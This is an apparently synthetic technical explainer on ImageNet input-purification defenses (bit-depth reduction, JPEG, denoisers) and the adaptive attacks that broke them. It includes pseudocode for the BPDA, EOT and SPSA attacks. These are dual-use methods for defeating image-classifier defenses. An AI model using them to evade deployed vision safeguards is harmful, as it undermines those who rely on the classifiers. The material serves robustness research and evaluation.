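# Input purification defenses on ImageNet and the attacks that broke them

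## Adversarial images and the idea of cleaning the input

Input purification is a family of defenses that transform every image before it reaches an image classifier. The transformation might be JPEG compression or a denoising neural network, and the defender hopes it will remove whatever an attacker has added to the image. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers reported high accuracy on attacked photographs for several such defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and then *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) cut the accuracy of the leading ones to 0% with attacks that took the transformation into account.

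The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures from the web. The subset that most researchers use has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*), plus 50,000 validation images. The organizers have not released the test labels, so published accuracies are nearly always measured on the validation images.

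A classifier f takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each category. Its prediction is the category with the highest probability, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of images it predicts correctly. ResNet-50 and Inception v3, two networks that recur in this literature, reach about 76% and 78% on unmodified ImageNet images. A purification defense applies a transformation g to the image before classifying it, so the prediction comes from f(g(x)) instead of f(x).

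### How attackers find adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the phenomenon in image classification. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by about one intensity step, a change no viewer can see. The classifier's answer changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to figures reproduced in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

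They found the perturbation with a single calculation. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss on image x with true label y, a number that grows as the probability of y shrinks. The gradient of L with respect to x lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises when that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that networks already use in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the signs and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε in the direction that hurts:

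$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m, then moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε at 4/255 of the brightness range, the shift is about 2,360 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of n and is about 6 times the average weight here. An adversarial perturbation therefore gets its strength almost entirely from the many tiny changes that shift the score in the same direction, rather than from the size of any single change.

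FGSM is fast and crude, because the gradient describes the loss only in the neighborhood of x. Even so, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found that it halved the top-1 accuracy of Inception v3 on the ImageNet validation set at the smallest perturbations they tried. The obvious improvement is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in this literature, does so:

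$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one intensity level, taking five steps when ε was 4 levels and twenty when it was 16. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps.

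Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from a random point inside the permitted range. To test how much the starting point mattered, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, and the final losses for a given image clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny color pictures), and it depended on useful gradients. Many purifiers contain a step without a useful gradient, so attackers had to find a substitute, such as a differentiable approximation of that step.

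The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image, without setting a size limit in advance. It minimizes the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty that drops to zero once a wrong category scores higher than the right one.

None of these searches is guaranteed to find an adversarial example when one exists, so if PGD finds none, the image may still have one. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only establish an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound needs a proof. Robust accuracy, the share of images that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit, is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack can lower it.

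### Measuring a perturbation

Most papers limit the largest change to any single pixel value. This largest change is the L∞ distance, and its limit ε is the perturbation budget. An attacker may alter every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than ε.

Papers give the same budget on different scales. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) uses that scale when it gives ε as 4 or 16. Other papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so 4 intensity steps become 4/255, or about 0.0157, and 16 become about 0.063. The figure 0.031, common in papers from 2018, is 8 steps. Some networks use a different input range. The panda's ε of 0.007 was one intensity step in GoogLeNet's range, whereas one step on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.0039. Kurakin and colleagues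 kept most of their experiments at 16 steps or below because viewers perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

The second measure is Euclidean. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, divide the length of the perturbation by the length of the image and average the result over the test images. For one image the normalized L2 dissimilarity is

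$$\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

This measure limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it in some pixels. No fixed factor converts it to ε, because it also depends on how bright the image is and how many pixels change. It is largest when every value changes by the full ε, in which case it equals ε divided by the root-mean-square pixel value. Guo and colleagues give both figures for one iterative attack, with ε = 0.03 and a dissimilarity of 0.075, which matches this formula for an image with a root-mean-square value of 0.4. For the same image, an ε of 4/255 could produce a dissimilarity of at most 0.039.

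The accuracies also need checking, because papers compute them over different sets of images. Guo and colleagues count all test images, so their ceiling is the 76% that ResNet-50 scores without an attack. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) discards the images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, so its ceiling is 100%.

### Why purification appealed

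The main alternative was adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, a search over the set S of permitted perturbations δ. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the network's weights θ. This is slow because PGD has to approximate the inner maximum again for every batch of images, and each of its steps requires a full round of backpropagation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) gives a rule of thumb that the training time is the ordinary training time multiplied by the number of attack steps.

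Adversarial training on ImageNet took a prohibitive amount of computation. Kannan and colleagues, who wrote that nobody had yet scaled PGD training to the dataset, used 53 machines with one graphics processor each for about six days. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes training against a 30-step attack on 128 graphics processors, which took 38 hours for one network and 52 for a deeper one, or about 4,900 and 6,700 processor-hours. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) describes clusters of this size as far beyond the reach of most organizations. It introduced a method that needs less computation because it computes the attack step from a backward pass that training already requires.

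Purifiers promised to avoid much of the computation that adversarial training requires. Pixel deflection, the defense of Prakash and colleagues, has three settings to tune and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. The denoiser of Liao and colleagues does need training, but it took under 30 passes over 210,000 attacked images. The adversarially trained network they compared it with took about 200 passes over 1.2 million images, so it processed at least 38 times as many. They also reported that a denoiser trained with one classifier protected a different one. Guo and colleagues argued that adversarial training prepares a network for a particular attack, whereas a transformation designed without reference to the classifier or the attack should work across many of both. However, they got their own best results by training the classifier on transformed images, so those results did require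 retraining.

Cleaning the input also had a physical intuition behind it, though there was early evidence against relying on it. If a perturbation works only because thousands of tiny changes line up with the gradient, then almost any disturbance of the pixels should break the alignment and leave the object recognizable. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and fed the photographs to the classifier. A large fraction still fooled it, although nobody had designed them to survive printing and photographing. To quantify such tests, they introduced the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that a transformation returns to the correct label. Prakash and colleagues later used the same measure to rank defenses.

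Adversarial training has since become practical enough for a public leaderboard, though *Generalist++* (2025) still attributes its limited use on large datasets to the computation it requires. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. For the 30 ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found a mean clean accuracy of 73.12%, about 8.5 points below that of the same architectures with ordinary training. Their mean robust accuracy was 46.69% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. A purifier that worked as its designers hoped would have comfortably exceeded both figures.

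### The designer's dilemma

The transformation g has to destroy the perturbation and keep the content, but it cannot reliably separate them. Fur, grass and fabric consist of small differences between neighboring pixels, as does an adversarial perturbation, so a strong g blurs away both. Prakash and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy on clean images the biggest obstacle for this kind of defense, and cite an 8% loss from JPEG compression in earlier work.

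A gentle g keeps clean images recognizable because g(x) ≈ x, but it may also leave much of the perturbation in place. The closeness of g(x) to x also helps an attacker who knows about g, since attacking f alone is a fair approximation to attacking f(g(x)).

Guo and colleagues wanted a defense that would remove the perturbation and preserve the content, but also keep working when the attacker has information about it. They proposed making g complicated, random and non-differentiable, so that even an attacker who knew both f and g would struggle to compute a useful gradient. Whether the defense works against such an attacker depends on whether the missing gradient really stops them, and an experiment can test this only if its attacker knows about g.

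### What the attacker knows

The defense papers' terms for attackers are misleading. Athalye and colleagues complained in 2018 that authors were using "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for different sets of assumptions. The table uses their definition of a white-box attacker, who has full access to the classifier and the defense and knows how the defense draws its random numbers, but not which numbers it will draw at test time. An oblivious attacker computes the attack on the classifier alone, without knowing that g exists.

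| What the attacker knows | Name | Guo and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Prakash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f only | Oblivious attack | "gray-box" (once "white-box") | "white-box" | "white-box" (once "black-box") |
| f and g, but not the random draws | White-box attack | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| f, g and the random draws | Stronger than white-box | not tested | no random draws in g | not tested |

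So when Liao and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues report robustness to white-box attacks, they mean attacks on the undefended model. Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word. Whether such attacks are a fair test is disputed, but they don't test a defense against the attacker in the second row of the table. For a deterministic g, such as JPEG compression at a fixed quality, the second and third rows describe the same attacker.

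"Black-box" usually describes an attacker who lacks even the classifier's weights and attacks a substitute network, expecting the same perturbation to fool the classifier too. Liao and colleagues tested this with images computed against a different network, Inception v4. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defense is complete, to target that defense in particular.

### Targeted and untargeted success

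An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, often at random. To run PGD toward a target, the attacker replaces the true label with the target in the loss, then minimizes the loss instead of maximizing it.

When a dataset has ten categories as distinct as ship and frog, any misclassification is a substantial error. But ImageNet's 1,000 categories include many that are nearly the same, such as Indian and African elephants or different breeds of sled dog. Changing a label from one of these to another is easy and is weak evidence of a strong attack. Prakash and colleagues found that in nearly 40% of cases, the adversarial image's label was the classifier's second choice for the original. Some untargeted successes also require no attack at all, since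 ResNet-50 mislabels about a quarter of unmodified ImageNet images. An image will almost never be classified as one random target out of 999 by accident, so a high targeted success rate means that the attacker controls the output. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues attack ImageNet defenses with random targets and report the success rate alongside accuracy.

Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against than targeted ones. A system can resist every push toward a random distant category and still mistake one kind of elephant for another under an untargeted attack, so accuracy under targeted attacks overstates its robustness. Kannan and colleagues reported only targeted results for their ImageNet defense. Guo and colleagues used untargeted attacks, as did Prakash and colleagues, but in both cases the attackers did not know the defense was there.

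## How an attacker gets a gradient through a step that has none

An attacker who knows about the transformation wants to run PGD on the whole defended system, f(g(x)), and needs the gradient of its loss with respect to the original pixels. Let L(z, y) be the bare classifier's loss on an input z. The defended system's loss on an image x is then L(g(x), y), and the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

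$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(z, y)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The second factor is the usual gradient of the classifier f, computed by backpropagation at the transformed image g(x) instead of at x. The first factor is the transpose of the Jacobian of g, the matrix that lists how fast each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. If g is differentiable, as a denoising network is, the attacker can compute this factor by backpropagation too, treating g and f as one longer network. If g rounds its values or picks the closest match from a library, the Jacobian is zero or undefined.

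### One pixel through 3-bit rounding

The function q(x) = round(7x)/7 rounds each pixel value to the nearest of eight brightness levels, spaced 1/7 apart from 0 to 1. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the seven jumps between levels, where it doesn't exist, so the Jacobian is all zeros for almost every image. The gradient of the defended system's loss is then also zero, whatever the classifier. PGD uses the sign of this gradient, which is zero too, so its steps leave the image unchanged.

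That zero is correct for infinitesimal changes, but attackers make finite ones. For example, a pixel at x = 0.48 gives 7x = 3.36, which rounds to 3, so the output is 3/7, or about 0.429. If the classifier's loss rises as this output gets brighter, the classifier's gradient at 3/7 is positive, but multiplying it by the true derivative of q gives 0.

The attacker now treats the derivative of q as 1. The product is then positive, so the attacker raises the pixel by 0.01. At 0.49 the output is still 3/7, so the classifier's gradient is unchanged and the attacker raises the pixel by 0.01 again. At 0.50, 7x is exactly 3.5, which rounds up to 4, and the output jumps to 4/7, or about 0.571. Raising the input by 0.02, about 5 intensity steps out of 255, has raised the output by 0.143, about 36 steps.

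A pixel that starts at 0.44 would need to rise by 0.06 to reach the same jump, but a budget of 8/255 allows only 0.031. If pixel values are spread evenly over the brightness range, the attacker can push about 22% of them up to the next level within that budget.

### The straight-through gradient

Athalye and colleagues justify the pretense by the closeness of g(x) to x. The identity function has the identity matrix as its Jacobian, and putting that matrix into the chain rule gives

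$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) \approx \nabla_z L(z, y)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attacker transforms the image, computes the gradient of the classifier alone at the transformed image, and applies that gradient, called the straight-through gradient, to the untransformed image.

The derivation has a gap, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. The rounding function q never moves a value by more than 1/14, yet its slope is 0 where the identity's is 1. Closeness does limit the average slope over a finite move. If g never changes a pixel value by more than η, then for a move of size h in a one-pixel example

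$$\left|\frac{g(x+h) - g(x)}{h} - 1\right| \le \frac{2\eta}{h}$$

When h is large compared with η, the average slope must be near 1. But an attacker's moves are small. For q and a move of 0.02, the bound is about 7.1, which is too loose to keep the average slope near 1. The slope is 0 for most pixels and about 7.1 for the few that cross a jump.

The approximation is therefore poor for any one pixel, and its justification has to come from averaging. Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, prove one version. If u is random noise that is uniform over the width of one rounding step, then

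$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\mathrm{round}(x + u)\big] = x, \qquad u \sim U\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For example, the pixel at 0.48 has a scaled value of 3.36. With such noise added, it rounds to 4 in 36% of draws and to 3 in the other 64%, so the mean is 3.36. The straight-through gradient therefore uses the exact derivative of a smoothed version of the rounding step.

A photograph provides much of this averaging without any noise, because its pixel values lie at different distances from the nearest jump. If the values are spread evenly, raising them all by 0.02 pushes 14% of them across a jump. Each of those gains 1/7, so the average gain over all pixels is 0.02, the same as under the identity. Errors at single pixels matter little as long as they cancel in the sum. They cancel less well in a large area of uniform color, where all the pixels cross a jump together or not at all.

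The trick is much older than adversarial examples. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the perceptron of the 1950s, whose training rule treats a hard threshold as if it were the identity. Geoffrey Hinton proposed it for multi-layer networks in a 2012 lecture. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named it the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). They wanted to train networks with on-off units that could switch off large parts of the computation. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the straight-through version had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven designs they compared. They also called it "clearly a biased estimator". The gradient estimate has the right sign for a single layer of such units,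 but they could not guarantee this for several layers.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

The identity doesn't work when a transformation's output doesn't resemble its input. Thermometer encoding, a defense for CIFAR-10 pictures, turns each pixel value into a row of bits, one for each threshold that the value might exceed. With ten thresholds, 0.66 becomes ten bits, with six or seven ones followed by zeros, depending on where the thresholds start. Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the same threshold. At a budget of 0.031, their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, while the designers' own attack had left it at 50%.

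The general method is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For a layer h without a useful derivative, wherever it sits in the network, the attacker chooses a differentiable stand-in s with s(x) ≈ h(x). The forward pass runs h, and the backward pass multiplies by the Jacobian of s. The straight-through gradient is the case where s is the identity. The stand-in can also be a trained network. Yin and colleagues mention a 2018 classifier whose designers replaced its awkward final layer with a pre-trained fully connected layer during backpropagation. BPDA also applies when h has an exact derivative that is useless for finding an adversarial example, as can happen when a purifier runs for many iterations.

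Against a purifier g that draws no random numbers, the full attack is a small modification of PGD:

```
input: image x, true label y, budget ε, step size α, number of steps T

x' = x
repeat T times:
    z = g(x')                         # the real transformation
    if f(z) predicts a label other than y: return x'
    v = gradient of L(z, y) at z      # exact, by backpropagation through f
    d = transpose(Jacobian of s at x') · v
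                                      # straight-through case: d = v
    x' = x' + α · sign(d)
    move x' back to within ε of x and into the range 0 to 1
return x' if f(g(x')) predicts a label other than y, otherwise report failure
```

For a targeted attack, the attacker changes the loss as in ordinary PGD and stops only when the system outputs the target.

Each step requires one run of g, one forward and one backward pass through f, and a backward pass through s if s is not the identity. The attacker may need more steps than against an undefended classifier because each step is slightly off. Athalye and colleagues report that the errors average out over many steps.

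### Why the stand-in runs only backward

Replacing g with s everywhere would give an ordinary differentiable network to attack, but it would differ from the one the defender runs. When s is the identity, the resulting network is the bare classifier, and the attack is an oblivious one.

An attacker who uses the identity in both directions can stop too early. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.48 and the classifier changes its answer once its input exceeds 0.485. This attacker raises the pixel to 0.49, sees the answer change, and stops. But the defended system rounds 0.49 to 3/7, which is below 0.485, and gives the original answer. An attacker who runs the real rounding in the forward pass sees that the answer hasn't changed at 0.49, takes another step, and succeeds at 0.50.

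With the real g in the forward pass, the attacker also computes the classifier's gradient at the image the classifier actually receives. The stand-in can still introduce an error into each step, but the next forward pass computes the system's real output after that step. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which purifies images with a generative model. They don't give accuracies for these comparisons, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the one-pixel example.

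### When the stand-in points the wrong way

A step αd helps the attacker only if it raises the real loss, so that L(g(x + αd), y) > L(g(x), y). BPDA should fail when a finite step in the stand-in's direction doesn't raise this loss, which can happen in at least two ways.

First, the loss can bend between two output levels. Yang and Aamodt construct a minimal case in which a single number θ is adjusted to minimize c(round(θ)), where c(ψ) = ψ³ − ψ/4. At −1, 0 and 1, c equals −0.75, 0 and 0.75, so θ should decrease to reduce the loss. But the derivative of c at 0 is −1/4, so for any θ between −0.5 and 0.5 the straight-through gradient has the wrong sign and gradient descent increases θ. Once θ reaches 0.5, it rounds to 1, where the derivative is 2.75, and descent pushes it back down. θ then oscillates around 0.5 indefinitely and never gets below −0.5, where the loss would fall to −0.75. The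 cause is a shallow dip in c between 0 and 1, which makes the derivative at 0 negative even though rounding never produces a value between 0 and 1.

An attacker could get stuck the same way. If the loss has a positive slope at 3/7 but is lower at 4/7 than at 3/7, the pixel from the earlier example will hover around 0.50, even though moving it down to 2/7 might have helped the attack.

*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) makes this more general for layers that choose randomly among discrete outputs. The true gradient depends on differences in loss between pairs of outputs. In expectation, the straight-through gradient replaces each difference with its first-order approximation:

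$$L(z_i) - L(z_j) \;\longrightarrow\; \nabla L(z_j)^{\top}(z_i - z_j)$$

The replacement is exact if the loss is linear. Otherwise, its error depends on how much the loss curves and how far apart the outputs are. This suggests coarse rounding should be harder to attack with a straight-through gradient than fine rounding. With 3-bit rounding, adjacent levels are 36 intensity steps apart, and a classifier's loss can curve more over that distance than over one or two steps.

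A smoother stand-in doesn't solve the problem. Yang and Aamodt tried soft rounding, a staircase with sloped edges, on the same example and got the same wrong sign. The derivative of any increasing function is positive, so multiplying by it cannot turn a negative gradient positive. Because PGD uses only the gradient's signs, every stand-in with a positive slope gives exactly the same attack as the identity if the transformation acts on each pixel value separately. The choice of stand-in matters only for attacks that use the gradient's magnitudes, such as Carlini and Wagner's, or for transformations that mix pixels.

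The straight-through gradient can also fail when the transformation mixes pixels. Suppose g replaces two neighboring pixels with their mean, and the classifier's gradient at the two outputs is (3, −1). The true gradient with respect to the inputs is (1, 1), so the attacker should brighten both pixels. The straight-through gradient has signs (+, −), so the attacker brightens one pixel and darkens the other by the same amount, which leaves the mean unchanged. Because this g is differentiable, the attacker would just use its Jacobian. If the transformation also rounded, a sensible stand-in would keep the averaging and leave out only the rounding.

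Some theory covers when a stand-in can be trusted, but it concerns training networks whose internal values are coarsely rounded, which means adjusting weights instead of pixels. Yin and colleagues studied a network with two layers of weights, on-off units between them and normally distributed inputs. They compared three stand-ins for the on-off step: the identity, a ramp that is flat below zero (the ReLU function), and the same ramp with a ceiling at 1. They proved that with either ramp, the expected stand-in gradient never points against the true gradient of the average loss, and the loss falls at every step if the steps are small enough. The identity's gradient also correlates with the true gradient over most of the space, but it doesn't shrink to zero near certain local minima, so it pushes the weights away from them and the loss rises.

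Their experiments showed the same instability. A 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 4-bit internal values reached 91.24% accuracy with the capped ramp, 86.59% with the plain ramp and 54.16% with the identity. When they resumed training from the good solutions using the identity, the network drifted away from those solutions even at a tiny learning rate. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) likewise reports a severe loss of gradient accuracy when a popular stand-in did not match the random layer it replaced.

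Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, explains one case in which the identity does work. The network has two layers and on-off units, and its trained weights start at zero. The straight-through update is not the gradient of this network's own loss. If the network is wide enough, however, it is exactly a subgradient step (a gradient step that allows for kinks) on another loss, which is convex:

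$$F(u) = \max(0,\, -y\,u^{\top}x)$$

Here u is a single vector that summarizes all the trained weights, and y is +1 or −1. The network's answer always has the same sign as uᵀx, so reducing this second loss also corrects the network's mistakes. The learner follows this loss instead of the intended one, but its solutions are still correct.

None of these results covers an attack on a real purifier, where the attacker has a deep network and one particular photograph. The guarantees concern shallow networks, and several also need well-behaved random inputs. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) proves convergence for a small binary network with normally distributed inputs and reports experiments in which the guarantee fails for a broader class of distributions.

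An attacker's task is easier than a learner's. Training has to settle at a good solution, so being pushed away from one is a serious defect. *Beyond Discreteness* describes this behavior under noisy labels, where the weights repeatedly land exactly on the optimum and then leave it. An attacker needs to find an adversarial image only once, and can check each attempt with a forward pass through the real system. If the real loss doesn't rise over many steps, the stand-in may be bad, in which case the surviving accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

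### Averaging over random transformations

Guo and colleagues relied on randomness as well as on missing derivatives. When g draws random numbers, every run gives a different gradient, and a perturbation that suits one draw may fail on the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye had developed it with other co-authors in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), to make images that stay adversarial when the camera's angle or viewpoint changes. Instead of the loss for one draw, the attacker maximizes the average loss over the distribution T from which the defense draws its transformation t. For differentiable transformations, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, and the attacker estimates it from k draws:

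$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(t(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_i(x), y)$$

Against a randomized defense, the attacker has to draw new random transformations at every step. Cihang Xie and colleagues designed a defense that randomly resizes each ImageNet picture and pads it with zeros. When they attacked it using a fixed set of 21 resizing patterns, out of more than 12,000 possible, the system still classified 32.8% of images correctly. They considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbations from this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. By drawing new patterns at each step, they reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the system was wrong in all ten runs.

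The number of draws per step can be small because successive steps do some of the averaging. Athalye and colleagues found k = 10 sufficient against a defense that randomly switches off units inside the network. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked the resizing defense using the gradient for one newly sampled pattern at each step, and accuracy fell from 36% to about 1% at a budget of 2/255.

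EOT alone can't handle a transformation that is both random and non-differentiable, because the gradient of the average is then no longer the average of the gradients. For example, when x is rounded with random noise one step wide, the average output of q is x itself, which has a slope of 1. But each draw has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so the average of the slopes is 0 however many draws the attacker takes.

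The solution is to use BPDA inside the average. Athalye and colleagues did so against total variation minimization and image quilting, which are both random and non-differentiable. Each draw runs the real transformation forward and the stand-in backward:

```
input: image x, true label y, budget ε, step size α,
       number of steps T, number of draws k

x' = x
repeat T times:
    total = 0
    repeat k times:
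        draw a new random transformation t
        z = t(x')                        # the real transformation
        v = gradient of L(z, y) at z     # exact, by backpropagation through f
        total = total + transpose(Jacobian of s at x') · v

# straight-through case: add v
    x' = x' + α · sign(total / k)
    move x' back to within ε of x and into the range 0 to 1
test x' on new random draws and return it
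```

If a random transformation changes the image's geometry, the attacker's differentiable stand-in has to change it the same way, so the attacker must build the stand-in separately for each random draw. A random crop also changes the geometry, but it is differentiable, so the attacker needs only expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to k. With 10 draws per step and 1,000 steps, the attacker runs the transformation and the classifier's forward and backward passes 10,000 times each for one image.

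### SPSA, a check that needs no gradient

An attacker can also estimate the gradient without derivatives, by measuring how the loss responds to finite changes in the input. The obvious way is to raise and then lower one pixel value at a time, which takes 301,056 forward passes per gradient for an image with 150,528 values. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, instead changes all the values at once in random directions.

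Uesato and colleagues used SPSA as an adversarial attack. They minimize a margin M(x), the defended system's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin becomes negative when the system misclassifies the image.

```
input: image x, budget ε, probe size δ, step size α,
       number of directions n, number of steps T

x' = x + a random perturbation within the budget
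repeat up to T times:
    for i = 1 to n:
        draw v_i, a random +1 or -1 for every pixel value
        d_i = v_i · (M(x' + δ·v_i) - M(x' - δ·v_i)) / (2δ)
    x' = x' - α · (d_1 + ... + d_n) / n
    move x' back to within ε of x and into the permitted range
    stop if M(x') is far enough below zero
```

If M is smooth, the difference in the fourth line of the loop is approximately 2δ times the dot product of v_i with the gradient. Multiplying by v_i and averaging over random signs gives back the gradient, because the contributions from other pixels cancel on average. With a single direction they don't cancel, and in an image of this size the error in the estimate is about 388 times as long as the gradient. Averaging over 8,192 directions, as Uesato and colleagues did, reduces the error to about 4.3 times the gradient's length. The estimate is still noisy, but its direction agrees with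 the gradient far better than a random one would.

Every direction requires two forward passes, so a step with n directions takes 2n. With 8,192 directions, that is 16,384 forward passes per step, or about 1.6 million for one image at the maximum of 100 steps. Many of the attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. A BPDA step with a deterministic purifier needs only one forward and one backward pass.

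Using too few directions per step can make a model look robust when it isn't. Uesato and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that scored 75% on clean ImageNet images, using a perturbation budget of 2/255 and up to 300 steps. Its accuracy fell to 29% with 256 directions per step, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192.

SPSA has the advantage of measuring the whole system, including any rounding. In Yang and Aamodt's example, a large enough probe would show that the loss is higher at 1 than at 0 and lower at −1, so the estimate would have the right sign. But a probe that is too small can miss the jumps. Uesato and colleagues used δ = 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, probing the pixel at 0.48 by that amount gives 0.47 and 0.49, which both round to 3/7, so this pixel contributes no signal. Pixels closer to a jump do contribute, and a larger δ would include more of them but make the estimate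 blurrier.

SPSA needs no stand-in, so it is a useful check on attacks that use one. Uesato and colleagues used it to reduce a classifier with JPEG compression to 0% accuracy. They also ran it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where they had no particular reason to suspect a hidden gradient. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This is decent evidence that PGD was getting useful gradients from the network.

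Yang and Aamodt combine the two approaches when training networks with coarse weights. They mix the straight-through direction into the random ones and measure the loss on both sides of the current weights. If the straight-through direction doesn't affect the measured loss, the update along it shrinks almost to zero. This takes two extra forward passes per step, and on a small digit classifier it matched the loss of plain SPSA with 796 times less computation. An attacker could test a doubtful stand-in the same way.

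SPSA is least practical when the purifier is slow, because every forward pass runs g. Uesato and colleagues tested most defenses on 1,000 images but had only enough computation to test PixelDefend on 100, since it solves an optimization problem for each image. They reduced its accuracy to 10% and warned that a search using more computation might find more adversarial examples.

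## Bit-depth reduction and image compression

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are among the oldest purifiers and still require the least computation. Neither needs training, and both remove information by rounding. Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values, whereas JPEG rounds the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. Other researchers had already tested each method before Guo and colleagues included both in their ImageNet experiments.

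### Rounding the pixel values

Bit-depth reduction is meant to round away perturbations much smaller than the gap between two levels. With 3 bits per color channel, a pixel value exactly on a level would have to move 18 intensity steps before it rounded differently, so a perturbation limited to 8/255 would not change its rounded value.

Values close to a rounding threshold are not safe. The 22% of evenly spread values that this budget can push to the next level each move by 1/7 of the range, so the average shift over all pixels is still 8/255. The same holds for any gap Δ larger than the budget ε, because the share of values that cross is ε/Δ and each moves by Δ:

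$$\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta} \times \Delta = \epsilon$$

The number of bits cancels out. Coarser rounding lets fewer pixels through but moves each of them further.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the change in score depends only on this total, so the attacker can shift the score about as far with rounding as without it. Which pixel values lie near a threshold varies by chance, but across 150,528 values this variation changes the total by only about 0.5%. The attacker can also leave alone the 78% of values that are not near a threshold, which cuts the Euclidean length of the perturbation by more than half. Rounding therefore gives a linear classifier no worst-case protection against an attacker who knows the thresholds.

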